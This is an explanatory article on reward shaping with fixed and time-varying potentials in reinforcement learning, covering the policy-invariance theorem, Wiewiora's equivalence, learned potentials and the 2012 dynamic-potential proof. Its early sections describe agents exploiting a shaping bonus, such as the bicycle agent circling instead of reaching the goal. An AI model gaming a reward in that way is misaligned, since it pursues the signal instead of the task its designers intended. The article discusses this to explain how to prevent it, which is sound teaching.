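# Reward shaping with potentials that change over time

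## Rewards, potentials and why a fixed potential does no harm

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds extra reward to what the task provides, so that the agent gets useful feedback sooner. However, the agent may learn to collect the extra reward and neglect the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer assigns every situation a number, called its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in that number. Their theorem covers potentials that stay fixed while the agent learns, but a lot of later work uses potentials that change.

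### The learning problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule T(s'|s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', and a reward R(s, a, s') for each such move. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

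The example throughout this section is a corridor of four rooms, A, B, C and G. The agent starts in A and can step forward; in B and C it can also step back. Entering G gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other move gives 0.

The return is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to G gets its 10 on the third move, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. An agent that steps back to A once on the way gets its 10 two moves later, for a return of 6.56. Discounting makes the short route better here.

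A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Under the optimal policy in the corridor, going forward from B has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going back has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, because the agent uses a move to return to A and must then start over. An agent that knew these Q-values could act optimally by choosing the action with the larger one in each room.

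It normally does not know them, nor the transition probabilities from which it could compute them, so it estimates Q-values from experience. Temporal-difference methods do this after every single move. They compare the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, made of the reward just received plus the estimated value of the place the agent has reached, and shift the old estimate part of the way. Q-learning uses the best available next action for that comparison:

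Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa uses the action a' that the agent actually takes next (the name spells out state, action, reward, state, action):

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) gives the usual conditions under which Q-learning reaches the optimal Q-values: the agent experiences every state-action pair infinitely often, the rewards are bounded, and both exploration and the learning rate fall to zero. Exploration means taking actions that do not currently look best. A common scheme, ε-greedy, takes a random action with small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise.

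### Sparse reward and the circling bicycle

The corridor has a sparse reward, since only one move brings any. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with every estimate at zero. However long it wanders before first reaching G, it learns only about the last move, because the reward and the estimates are all zero in every earlier update. If it then walks straight to G again, some value spreads back to the move out of B, and the next straight walk spreads some to the move out of A. With four rooms, this delay is a minor problem. With a thousand rooms and an agent that starts out moving at random, the first arrival may take very long. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a robot that registers success only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in place.

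Reward shaping gives the agent feedback where the task reward gives none. The designer adds a shaping reward F to the task reward R and trains the agent on R + F, but still judges the result by R alone.

The standard example of shaping gone wrong comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). They used Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that spreads each update over the moves leading up to it, to teach an agent first to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. The agent had to solve both problems at once, and extra reward for progress towards the goal was meant to help. According to Bahrpeyma, the agent rode in circles, collecting the progress reward without ever reaching the goal.

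The mistake is easy to reproduce in the corridor if every forward move earns an extra 4 and backward moves carry no penalty. An agent that walks straight to G collects 4 + 3.6 + 0.81 × (4 + 10) = 18.9. An agent that shuttles between A and B forever collects 4 on every second move, which comes to 4/(1 − 0.81), or about 21.1. Shuttling has the higher return under these rewards, so better training would only make the agent shuttle more reliably.

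### Rewarding changes in potential

The 1999 remedy is to charge the agent for losing ground by the same measure that rewards it for gaining ground. The designer picks a potential function Φ (phi), which assigns each state a number saying how promising it is, and sets the shaping reward for a move from s to s' to

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Let Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(C) = 8, with Φ(G) = 0 because the potential at the end of an episode is zero by convention. The straight walk then earns the following shaping reward.

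| Move | Shaping reward F | Discount weight | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 1 | 2.50 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| C to G | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | 0.81 | −6.48 |
| Total | | | −2.00 |

The total is exactly −Φ(A), because the potentials of the later rooms cancel. When the agent arrives in B, it gains γΦ(B). When it leaves B on the next move, it loses Φ(B), discounted by γ, which cancels the gain. The same happens in C. The agent starts in A, so no earlier arrival cancels the loss of Φ(A) when it leaves. This is a telescoping sum. For a path of n moves, the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term is zero if the episode has ended, because the final potential is zero. In a task without end and with bounded potentials, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, because γⁿ does.

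So the shaping reward along any path that starts in A adds up to −2, however the agent behaves. The walk with one step back has five moves with shaping rewards of 2.5, −3.2, 2.5, 2.2 and −8, and their discounted sum is again −2. Since every path from a state loses the same amount, the average over all possible futures loses that amount too:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

In room B the two Q-values were 9 for going forward and 7.29 for going back. With shaping they become 4 and 2.29. Both drop by 5, so going forward is still better by 1.71. Shaping leaves the best action unchanged in every state, so the shaped task and the original have the same optimal policies. This property is called policy invariance.

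The same sum shows why the bicycle agent gains nothing by circling. One lap from A to B and back has a discounted shaping reward of 2.5 − 2.88 = −0.38. Whatever the agent does after the lap, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ(A) again, now with weight 0.81, which is −1.62. The total is −2, the same as without the lap. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) states this as a guarantee that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. A lap alone can still yield a gain. If Φ(A) were −2, the lap would gain 0.38, but the agent would have received that 0.38 later anyway if it had gone straight on.

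Ng and colleagues used this analysis to explain well-known failures of earlier shaping schemes, and they gave methods for building potentials from distance to the goal and from subgoals. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that the potential form is necessary in the sense that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies. Some other bonuses are still harmless. For example, a forward bonus of 1 in the corridor, instead of 4, leaves the straight walk optimal. But the designer has to know the transitions and rewards to be sure of that, and with that knowledge a learning agent is mostly unnecessary.

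None of this shows that shaping speeds up learning. Bahrpeyma finds that theory has explained when a solution of the shaped task also solves the original far more fully than it has explained when the shaped task is easier to solve. Potentials that rise along the route to the goal give the agent a signal from its first move. The same guarantee holds if they rise towards a dead end, but an agent that follows them will lose time there before it learns better.

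### Discounts, starting values and potentials over actions

The cancellation works only if the shaping reward and the return use the same γ, a rule that Devlin and Kudenko state alongside the formula. Suppose the designer drops the discount and uses Φ(s') − Φ(s) while the agent still discounts by 0.9. Arriving in C on the second move then adds 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and leaving it on the third subtracts 6.48, which leaves 0.72. The agent gains a little in this way each time it visits a promising room, but with the potentials above the gain is too small to matter. If all the potentials are ten times larger, the straight walk to G has a shaped return of 0.3, while shuttling between B and C for ever has one of about 44. The agent then does better by never reaching G, as in the bicycle example, where it rode in circles.

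A fixed potential also acts like a starting guess for the Q-values. Wiewiora compared two Q-learning agents with the same history of moves and rewards. One starts with some table of Q-values and receives the shaping reward. The other receives no shaping reward and starts with the same table, but with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. He proved that every update changes both tables by the same amount. For example, if the shaped agent in the corridor starts from zeros, its estimate on the first move, from A to B, is off by 2.5 + 0 − 0 = 2.5, and the other agent's is off by 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5.

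The two tables therefore differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. An agent whose choices depend only on the differences between Q-values behaves the same under both schemes. Wiewiora calls policies of this kind advantage-based. They include nearly all policies in common use, such as greedy, ε-greedy and Boltzmann soft-max, which gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability but rules none out. The result also holds for Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods.

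Wiewiora concludes that for a task small enough to have a table, one might as well load the potentials into it as starting values and skip the shaping. Shaping may still be useful with continuous states, where there is no table to fill. Earlier work on goal-directed tasks had shown that starting values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment keep it polynomial. Because shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to setting starting values, a badly chosen potential can cause the same exponential growth.

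The designer may want to recommend particular actions as well as particular places. For that the potential has to depend on the action too, and the shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the next action. Devlin and Kudenko note that earlier researchers had already extended the policy guarantee to such potentials. The sum telescopes as before, but what remains at the start is the potential of the first state and the first action together, so that Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). The amount subtracted now differs between actions, and the comparison between them can come out wrong. Let the designer favour going forward in B, with Φ(B, forward) = 5 and Φ(B, back) = 1. The shaped Q-values are 9 − 5 = 4 and 7.29 − 1 = 6.29, and an agent that picks the larger one goes back. The advice has produced the opposite of what it recommends. The agent has to add the potential back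 when it chooses, taking the action with the largest Q_shaped(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which restores 9 against 7.29. With potentials over states alone this step makes no difference, and it is easy to leave out.

Every cancellation so far has relied on a state's potential being the same when the agent leaves as when it arrived. That is a natural assumption if a person writes down the potentials beforehand. But doing that well requires knowing a good deal about the task already, and better information becomes available during training. The agent's value estimates improve, new places become familiar, and people watching it may revise their advice. We may therefore want to update the potential as the agent learns. A potential that differs from room to room is still fixed in the sense of the theorem. The harder case is one in which room B has a potential of 5 today and 7 tomorrow, perhaps changing while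 the agent is in the room. How much of the guarantee still holds if Φ changes during learning?

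## 2004–2010: potentials learned during training, without a proof

The most helpful potential is the optimal value function V*, which assigns each state the expected return under an optimal policy. In the corridor, V*(A) = 8.1, V*(B) = 9 and V*(C) = 10. With these values as potentials, task reward and shaping reward add up to 0 on every forward move (from A to B, for example, 0.9 × 9 − 8.1), while a step back from B to A gives 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. The agent can therefore recognise a mistake from a single move, without waiting for value to spread back from G, but the designer would have to solve the task first to know V*.

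Laud (2004), in the doctoral thesis *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that shaping speeds up learning by shortening what he calls the reward horizon, the delay between taking an action and being able to estimate its value accurately. Potentials equal to V* shorten it to one move, the minimum. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, conclude that even a rough approximation of the value function is a promising potential. They compare the problem to the one in search algorithms, which need an estimate of the remaining cost before they have found the route.

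So the approximation has to come from something easier than the task itself. *Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2005) has an agent practise on a series of easier, related tasks and learn to predict intermediate rewards for the harder ones. The methods below instead work out the potential from a simplified version of the current task, in most cases while the agent is already training on the full version.

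### Laud's rule for judging progress

Laud's method, which he calls dynamic shaping, suits a designer who can recognise progress but cannot put numbers on it. All potentials start at zero. The designer supplies a rule that looks at the agent's recent path and, at certain states called subgoals, judges it beneficial (A = 1), neutral (A = 0) or detrimental (A = −1). If the path took n moves from state s₀ to the subgoal s', the agent updates

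Φ(s') ← Φ(s') + α₂[Φ(s₀) + AΔ − γⁿΦ(s')].

The positive number Δ sets how much a good subgoal should be worth, and α₂ is a learning rate. The update stops changing Φ(s') when the shaping reward over the whole path, γⁿΦ(s') − Φ(s₀), equals AΔ. Suppose getting from A to C in two moves counts as good under the rule, with Δ = 1 and α₂ = 0.5. The potential of C goes from 0 to 0.5 on the first trip and to about 0.8 on the second, approaching 1/0.81, or about 1.23.

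Laud argues that the agent can rely on the shaping rewards at any stage without lasting harm, because they always have the potential form. He says the learner will converge to an optimal solution as long as the potential converges. This is plausible because once Φ stops changing, the agent faces a task with a static potential, and the usual convergence conditions for Q-learning allow any starting values, including those learned under earlier potentials. The agent still needs enough exploration and a large enough learning rate at that point to correct them.

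Laud is less hopeful about a potential that keeps changing. He writes that no one strategy may then be consistently reinforced, that the shaped task is not well defined, and that the agent may not find a good solution. A potential that grows without limit would rule out convergence. This can happen if the rule rewards a cycle, because each lap raises the potentials on which the next lap builds. Laud therefore wants the potential to be much easier to learn than the task, so that it settles quickly. Devlin and Kudenko later called his argument intuitive and summarised his view as being that the potential must converge before the agent can, which is somewhat firmer than his own wording. Bahrpeyma wrote in 2026 that it is still unresolved how fast a shaping reward can change without disrupting learning.

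### Marthi's coarse copy of the task

Marthi (2007), in *Automatic shaping and decomposition of reward functions*, replaced the judging rule with planning. The designer supplies a grouping of the states into abstract states, such as all the positions in one room, and a set of options, which are actions that last several moves, such as walking to the next room. The agent begins without shaping. For a set number of episodes it records where the options lead and what they earn, and it builds a small abstract MDP from these records. It then solves this MDP exactly, and every ordinary state takes the value of its group as its potential:

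Φ(s) = V̂(f(s)),

where f(s) is the group that contains s and V̂ is the optimal value function of the abstract MDP. From then on the agent learns the full task with shaping.

Marthi reports significantly faster learning in his experiments. The same paper considers agents with several parts that work at once, and shows by example that the reward often has to be shaped before a good way to divide it among the parts can be found. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) later applies the idea of solving a simplified task for its values to robotics, where a simulator with noise-free movements can serve as the simplified task.

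### Counting steps in a plan

A potential with a value for every group of states can encourage the agent to move in too many directions. Grześ and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in a 13-by-18-cell maze with rooms and six flags. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, where it receives a reward proportional to the number of flags it has brought. An agent can easily settle for picking up one flag near the goal and finishing.

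Their own method starts from a symbolic plan. The designer uses STRIPS, a planning notation that lists the preconditions and effects of each action, to describe which rooms connect and where the flags are. A standard planner then finds a sequence of room changes and flag pickups that reaches the goal. A state's potential is the position of its room and collected flags in that sequence, so it is 6 if they match the plan's room and flags after six steps.

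States outside the plan need a potential too. If it were zero, the agent would be penalized heavily for leaving the plan, and an agent whose plan relied on a door that did not exist might never leave the wall. Off-plan states therefore take the potential of the last plan state the agent visited. An agent can reach the same off-plan state from different points in the plan, so an array stores the highest potential so far for each one. This is meant to prevent continual changes in potential, which might keep the value function from converging.

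Grześ and Kudenko ran each setting ten times. Sarsa without shaping never learned to collect more than one flag. With the plan as potential, it learned to collect all six, though not in every run. Values from a solved abstract MDP, their basic version of Marthi's method, did worse than a simple count of collected flags. They could solve the MDP before training because they knew how the options behaved in this maze. The values rose along many routes at once, and in one run the agent entered 202 abstract states during the first 50 episodes, compared with 106 with the plan. It tried so many long routes that it learned none of them well before it settled on the short route with a single flag. They suggest shaping along only the best path from the abstract MDP.

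The agent's learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the potential. DynaQ, which learns a model of the environment and makes additional updates on simulated moves, collected 5.4 flags on average without shaping and all six in all ten runs with the plan-based potential. It also did better with bad plans. When the plan included a nonexistent door between two rooms, Sarsa failed badly while DynaQ came close to the best solution. When the planner did not know about one of the flags, only DynaQ with the plan-based potential did better than the plan. A real door missing from the plan harmed neither algorithm, because discovering it produced a large jump in potential.

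Policy invariance does not prevent these failures, because an agent that has a finite number of episodes and explores less over time may never find the best policy.

### Two learners at once

The 2010 method by Grześ and Kudenko needs neither a plan nor a model. It runs two learners on the same experience. One is ordinary Sarsa on a fine division of the states. The other learns a value V(z) for each coarse group z of fine states, and these values serve as the potential from the first episode. When the agent moves from s to s', in groups z and z', the coarse learner updates

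V(z) ← (1 − αᵥ)V(z) + αᵥ[rᵥ + γᵗV(z')],

where t counts the moves since its last update, and rᵥ is the reward that the designer passes on to the coarse level. It makes this update only if the agent has entered a different group or rᵥ is not zero. The fine learner then updates after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γV(z') − V(z) + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)].

In the corridor, let A and B form one group and C another, with αᵥ = 0.1. The first straight walk to G raises V(C) from 0 to 1. On the second walk, the move from B to C raises the value of the first group to 0.1 × 0.81 × 1 = 0.081 and gives the agent a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.081 = 0.819. The grouping hardly matters with four rooms, but in a corridor of a thousand rooms in groups of twenty, value reaches the starting group after about 50 straight walks, whereas plain Sarsa would need about a thousand to bring any value back to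 the first room.

Grześ and Kudenko tested the method on Mountain Car, where position and velocity are continuous. The agent earned 1 for reaching the top of the right hill and −1 for reaching the top of the left. The coarse learner ignored the negative rewards. They divided the states into three grids of increasing fineness and averaged ten runs on each.

| Grid | Fine states | Fine states per group | Episodes | Total reward, Sarsa | Total reward, with learned potential |
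|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 21 | 231 | 4 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,600 | 8 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 20 | about 47,000 | 1,500 | about 7,200 |

The advantage grew with the size of the problem, as one would expect from the corridor example. Total reward mainly reflects how early an agent starts to do well, so these figures are better evidence of learning speed than of the quality of the final policy. The method adds little computation, at most one coarse update per fine one. Choosing the groups is harder, and Grześ and Kudenko call it a mixture of art and engineering. If the groups leave out a relevant feature, the agent learns the wrong potential, and if they include irrelevant features, it learns the potential slowly. Burden and Kudenko (2020), in *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning*, found that the method did not extend well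 to deep learning, and adapted it for deep Q-networks.

The 2010 paper also has a version for R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment and assumes the maximum reward for any action it has tried too few times. This optimism drives exploration, and R-max keeps its guarantees under shaping if the potential never falls below the true optimal value. The agent gets such a potential by planning in a second model, where initially there are no walls and actions never fail. It corrects this model from experience and recomputes the potential whenever it replans.

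In a maze where actions slipped sideways a fifth of the time, the potential from the uncorrected model performed as well as a hand-written one based on straight-line distance, and both beat plain R-max. The corrected potential did better still. The corrected and uncorrected versions differed only in whether the potential improved with experience, so the result is useful evidence for changing a potential during training. All of the agents eventually earned reward at the same rate. R-max is an easy case, though, because it recomputes its values with a single potential each time it replans, so old and new potentials never mix in one calculation.

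### Which potentials had to settle

Devlin and Kudenko sorted these methods by whether they followed Laud's advice to make the potential settle before the agent. They counted Laud's own method, Marthi's and the 2010 work as following it. They wrote that the plan-based method never guarantees stability, yet its agent converged to an optimal policy, and they took this as a sign that the common intuition was wrong. The procedures themselves seem to divide differently.

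| Method | When the potential changes | What makes it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Laud, judged paths | Whenever the rule judges a path | Nothing automatic; the designer has to rule out cycles |
| Marthi, abstract MDP | Once, when the agent has solved the abstract MDP | The procedure itself |
| Grześ and Kudenko, plan steps | When the agent carries a higher plan step into an off-plan state | The stored values can only rise, and the plan's length limits them |
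| Grześ and Kudenko, coarse values | When the agent changes group or the coarse learner receives a reward | Nothing; the learning rate stays at 0.1 |
| Grześ and Kudenko, R-max | At each replanning | Each action can trigger replanning only once, apart from one final correction |

The plan-based potential can therefore change only a limited number of times, although some changes may come late in training. Its success is a weak counterexample to Laud for that reason, and Sarsa reached all six flags only in some runs. The coarse values of the 2010 method are a better test, because nothing in the algorithm stops them from changing. Grześ and Kudenko state that learning the potential and the policy together can converge to a stable solution, but they support this with the Mountain Car results rather than a proof.

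Even if a moving potential were harmless in itself, their algorithm would have another problem, because it updates V(z) just before it computes the shaping reward for leaving z. On the second walk through the corridor, the agent enters C when V(C) is 1, and the shaping reward adds that amount. As the agent leaves for G, the coarse update first raises V(C) to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9, and the shaping reward subtracts 1.9. The two no longer cancel, and the return from A is lower by 0.81 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Such gaps would vanish if the coarse values stopped changing, so Laud's advice is sound for this algorithm. Devlin and Kudenko present their 2012 proof that a potential may change with time as a justification of all these methods, but the proof requires the potential subtracted on leaving a state to be the same as the one added on arrival.

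## 2012: the proof that a potential may change with time

Devlin and Kudenko avoid the gaps in the coarse-value method of 2010 by attaching a time to each potential. During each visit to a room, the agent uses only one potential for the room, the one it had when the agent arrived. Devlin and Kudenko prove that under this rule the potential can keep changing throughout training without changing the optimal policy.

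### One number per visit

The shaping reward for a move from s to s' becomes

F(s, t, s', t') = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t' is the time at which it arrives in s'. In practice the agent looks up the potential of each state as it enters, adds the discounted value to its reward and stores the number. On the next move it subtracts the stored number, whatever the potential of that state has become in the meantime.

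This example uses the same corridor of rooms A, B, C and G, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 10 for entering G, but the potentials now change after every move.

| Time | Φ(A) | Φ(B) | Φ(C) | Φ(G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

An agent that walks straight to G is in A at time 0, B at time 1 and C at time 2, so the potentials it uses are 2, 7 and 10.

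| Move | Shaping reward F | Discount weight | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 7 − 2 = 4.3 | 1 | 4.30 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 10 − 7 = 2 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| C to G | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0.81 | −8.10 |
| Total | | | −2.00 |

The total is −Φ(A) at time 0, the same as if the potentials had never changed. By the time the agent enters C, the potential of B has dropped to 4, but the agent still subtracts 7, because that was B's potential when the agent entered it. If it subtracted 4 instead, 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 would be left over in the return.

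If the agent steps back to A once on the way, it is in B at time 1, in A at time 2, in B at time 3 and in C at time 4. Its shaping rewards are 4.3, 11, −14.6, 2.1 and −9. The step back brings 11 at once, more than the 10 for reaching the goal, because the potential of A has risen to 20 while the agent was away. But the 20 is subtracted as soon as the agent leaves A, and the discounted sum of the five shaping rewards is again −2. The shaped return is 8.1 − 2 = 6.1 for the straight walk and 6.56 − 2 = 4.56 for the walk with a step back, so the straight walk is better by 1.54, the same difference as without shaping.

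### The proof, line by line

The proof begins with one fixed sequence of states, actions and rewards, written s̄. Without shaping, its return is

U(s̄) = Σ γʲrⱼ,

where rⱼ is the task reward on move j and the sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With shaping, every move also brings a difference of potentials:

U_Φ(s̄) = Σ γʲ[rⱼ + γΦ(sⱼ₊₁, tⱼ₊₁) − Φ(sⱼ, tⱼ)].

Splitting this into three sums gives

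U_Φ(s̄) = Σ γʲrⱼ + Σ γʲ⁺¹Φ(sⱼ₊₁, tⱼ₊₁) − Σ γʲΦ(sⱼ, tⱼ).

The task rewards add up to the unshaped return U(s̄). The potentials that the agent gains on arrival, written out, are

γΦ(s₁, t₁) + γ²Φ(s₂, t₂) + γ³Φ(s₃, t₃) + …

and the potentials that it loses on departure are

Φ(s₀, t₀) + γΦ(s₁, t₁) + γ²Φ(s₂, t₂) + γ³Φ(s₃, t₃) + …

The two lists differ only in Φ(s₀, t₀), so everything else cancels:

U_Φ(s̄) = U(s̄) − Φ(s₀, t₀).

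This is the telescoping sum for a fixed potential, with times added. The terms still cancel because s₁ appears with the same time t₁ in both lists. The calculation doesn't relate a room's potential on one visit to its potential on the next, so the two may differ by any amount.

The next step goes from single sequences to Q-values. Taking action a in state s can lead to many different sequences, and the Q-value is the average of their returns, each weighted by its probability:

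Q(s, a) = Σ Pr(s̄ | s, a) U(s̄),

where the sum now runs over all the sequences. They all begin in s at the same time t, so each of them loses the same amount, Φ(s, t). The probabilities add up to 1, and the average therefore loses that amount too:

Q_Φ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, t).

The term that shaping subtracts does not depend on the action a. In room B, going forward has a Q-value of 9 and going back has a Q-value of 7.29. If the agent arrives when the potential of B is 7, the shaped values are 2 and 0.29. If it arrives when the potential is 5, they are 4 and 2.29. Going forward is better by 1.71 in both cases, so the best action in B stays the same. As with fixed potentials, an agent with an advantage-based policy, one that depends only on such differences, chooses actions from these values just as it would without shaping.

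According to Bahrpeyma, the shaped and unshaped tasks rank all policies in the same order from a given starting state, because shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀, t₀) from every policy's expected return. An agent that finds only the third-best policy in the shaped task has therefore also found the third-best policy in the original task.

A fixed potential gives each action in a state one shaped Q-value throughout training. With a changing potential, the shaped value of going forward from B is 2 on one visit and 4 on another, but an ordinary Q-table has only one entry for it. The proof compares the true values of actions at a given moment and does not analyze how the table's estimates track these changing values.

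### How much freedom this gives

The proof does not restrict why the potential changes. Bahrpeyma lists the agent's own value estimates, statistics of stored experience, human feedback and an outer loop as possible sources of change. The potential may be random, since the agent subtracts the same random number that it added one move earlier. The proof does restrict how an episode ends, how large potentials may grow and what information they may depend on.

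The formula also does not restrict how often the potential changes. If a designer revises it only between episodes, the potential is fixed within each episode, and the constant differs from one episode to the next. For example, if the potential of A at the start is 2 in one episode and 3 in the next, every policy loses 2 in the first and 3 in the second, so the comparison between policies is the same in both.

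Later researchers have relied heavily on this freedom to change the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites the 2012 result to explain why its method, which gets potentials from a model that handles both images and text, can keep improving them throughout training without biasing the agent towards suboptimal policies.

Some of the earlier methods let an action last several moves, as Marthi's options do. Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the doctoral thesis that restates the 2012 proof, gives the adjustment for this case. The agent has to discount the arrival potential by as many moves as the action took, which makes the shaping reward

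F = γ^Δt Φ(s') − Φ(s),

with Δt for the number of moves. The learning rule has to use the same power of γ when it discounts the value of s'. If an option takes the agent from A to C in two moves, for instance, it gains 0.81 × Φ(C) and loses Φ(A), and when it leaves C it loses Φ(C) with the weight 0.81, so the two amounts for C cancel.

Devlin also states the result more generally. Shaping of this form preserves any property of a task that depends only on the differences between expected returns or on their order. His example is a task with several rewards, such as speed and safety, where the aim is to find the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one reward while at least equalling them on the rest. For each reward, potential-based shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the same policies remain on the front.

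### Why no starting table can replace a changing potential

Wiewiora had shown that, with a fixed potential, a learner L that receives the shaping reward behaves just like a learner L′ that starts with the potentials in its table. Devlin and Kudenko's other main result is that this equivalence no longer holds when the potential changes.

One update in the corridor shows this. Before training, the potentials of B and C are 5 and 8. Learner L starts with all its values at zero, and learner L′ starts with 5 for both actions in B and 8 for both actions in C. The learning rate is 0.5. Both learners are in B and go forward to C, but when they arrive, the potential of C has dropped from 8 to 4. Neither learner has been in C before.

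| | Learner L, with shaping | Learner L′, with starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Q(B, forward) and Q(B, back) before the move | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| Error in the estimate for going forward | 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4 | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 |
| Q(B, forward) and Q(B, back) after the move | −0.7 and 0 | 6.1 and 5 |
| Better-looking action in B | back | forward |

If the potential had stayed at 8, both errors would have been 2.2, and the tables would still differ by 5 for both actions. Instead, they differ by 6.8 for going forward and by 5 for going back. The extra 1.8 is the learning rate times γ times the drop in potential, 0.5 × 0.9 × 4. It appears only in the entry for the action the agents just took, so it can reverse the order of the two actions, as it does here. From now on, the two learners may choose differently in B, even though their experience so far has been identical.

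L′ might have avoided the disagreement by starting with 4 in the entries for C, if the designer had known that the potential of C would drop to 4. Devlin and Kudenko rule this out because the changes are not necessarily known before learning begins. Suppose the potential of C could be either 4 or 12 when the agent arrives. If it is 12, the error of L is 0.9 × 12 − 5 = 5.8, its estimate for going forward rises to 2.9, and it prefers to go forward. The preference of L therefore depends on which potential occurs. L′ receives no shaping reward, so it has the same experience in both cases and must end up with the same table. Whatever values it starts with, it will disagree with L in at least one case.

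Resetting the table whenever the potential changes would not help either, because the learner would lose everything it had learned and would again behave differently from the shaped agent. A cleverer way of adjusting the table during training might work better, but Devlin and Kudenko point out that this would no longer be initialisation.

Devlin and Kudenko expect the disagreement to be temporary for an agent that learns alone. In the example, suppose that L goes on from C to G. It receives 10 for the goal and loses the potential of 4, and its estimate for that move rises from 0 to 3. The next time it tries going forward from B, with the potentials still at 5 and 4, its estimate for that action rises from −0.7 to 0.3. This is above the 0 for going back, so L prefers the correct direction again. The changed potential has affected how the agent explores but not the policy it should end up with.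 Devlin and Kudenko see this as the special use of a changing potential, since it lets a designer keep influencing exploration throughout training, whereas starting values can influence it only through what they were at the beginning.

With a fixed potential, the shaped agent's convergence follows from the equivalence between shaping and initialising the Q-values, because Q-learning converges from any starting values under the standard conditions. This argument no longer works when the potential changes, because the equivalence is lost. Devlin and Kudenko say that the shaped agent will still converge under the standard conditions, but their calculation with returns does not prove it, and they support the claim with an experiment.

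### Random potentials in a maze

The experiment uses potentials that are about as unhelpful as possible. An agent must get from a start cell to a goal cell in a maze, where the shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the agent has not reached the goal after 1,000 steps, the episode restarts.

Devlin and Kudenko trained three kinds of agent. The first received no shaping. The second received a new random potential between 0 and 50 for each cell it entered. The third also received a new random potential for each cell, but between 0 and the cell's distance from the goal, so cells farther away tended to have higher potentials. Neither kind of random potential ever settles, and the third agent's potentials draw it away from the goal.

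All the agents used tabular Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.05 and γ = 1. Their probability of taking a random action started at 0.4 and fell steadily to zero over the first 500 episodes. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes, and Devlin and Kudenko averaged the number of steps per episode over 100 runs.

Every kind of agent learned the 41-step route. The agents with random potentials took longer to do so.

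With random potentials between 0 and 50, a single move can bring a shaping reward of anything from −50 to 50, while the task's own penalty for a step is 1. The agent gains 25 on average for entering any cell, so the potentials give no information about the right direction and only add noise to the estimates. With a learning rate of 0.05, averaging out this noise takes many visits. If the biased potentials measure distance in cells, their average is half the distance to the goal, so a step away from the goal earns about 1 more, on average, than a step towards it.

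Devlin and Kudenko describe the uniform random potential as the worst possible case for this maze, because it represents no knowledge. The biased potential at least gives good advice in the parts of the maze where the correct route leads away from the goal. They attribute the slower learning to these particular potentials, not to changing potentials in general, and cite the methods from 2004 to 2010 as examples where a changing potential speeds up learning.

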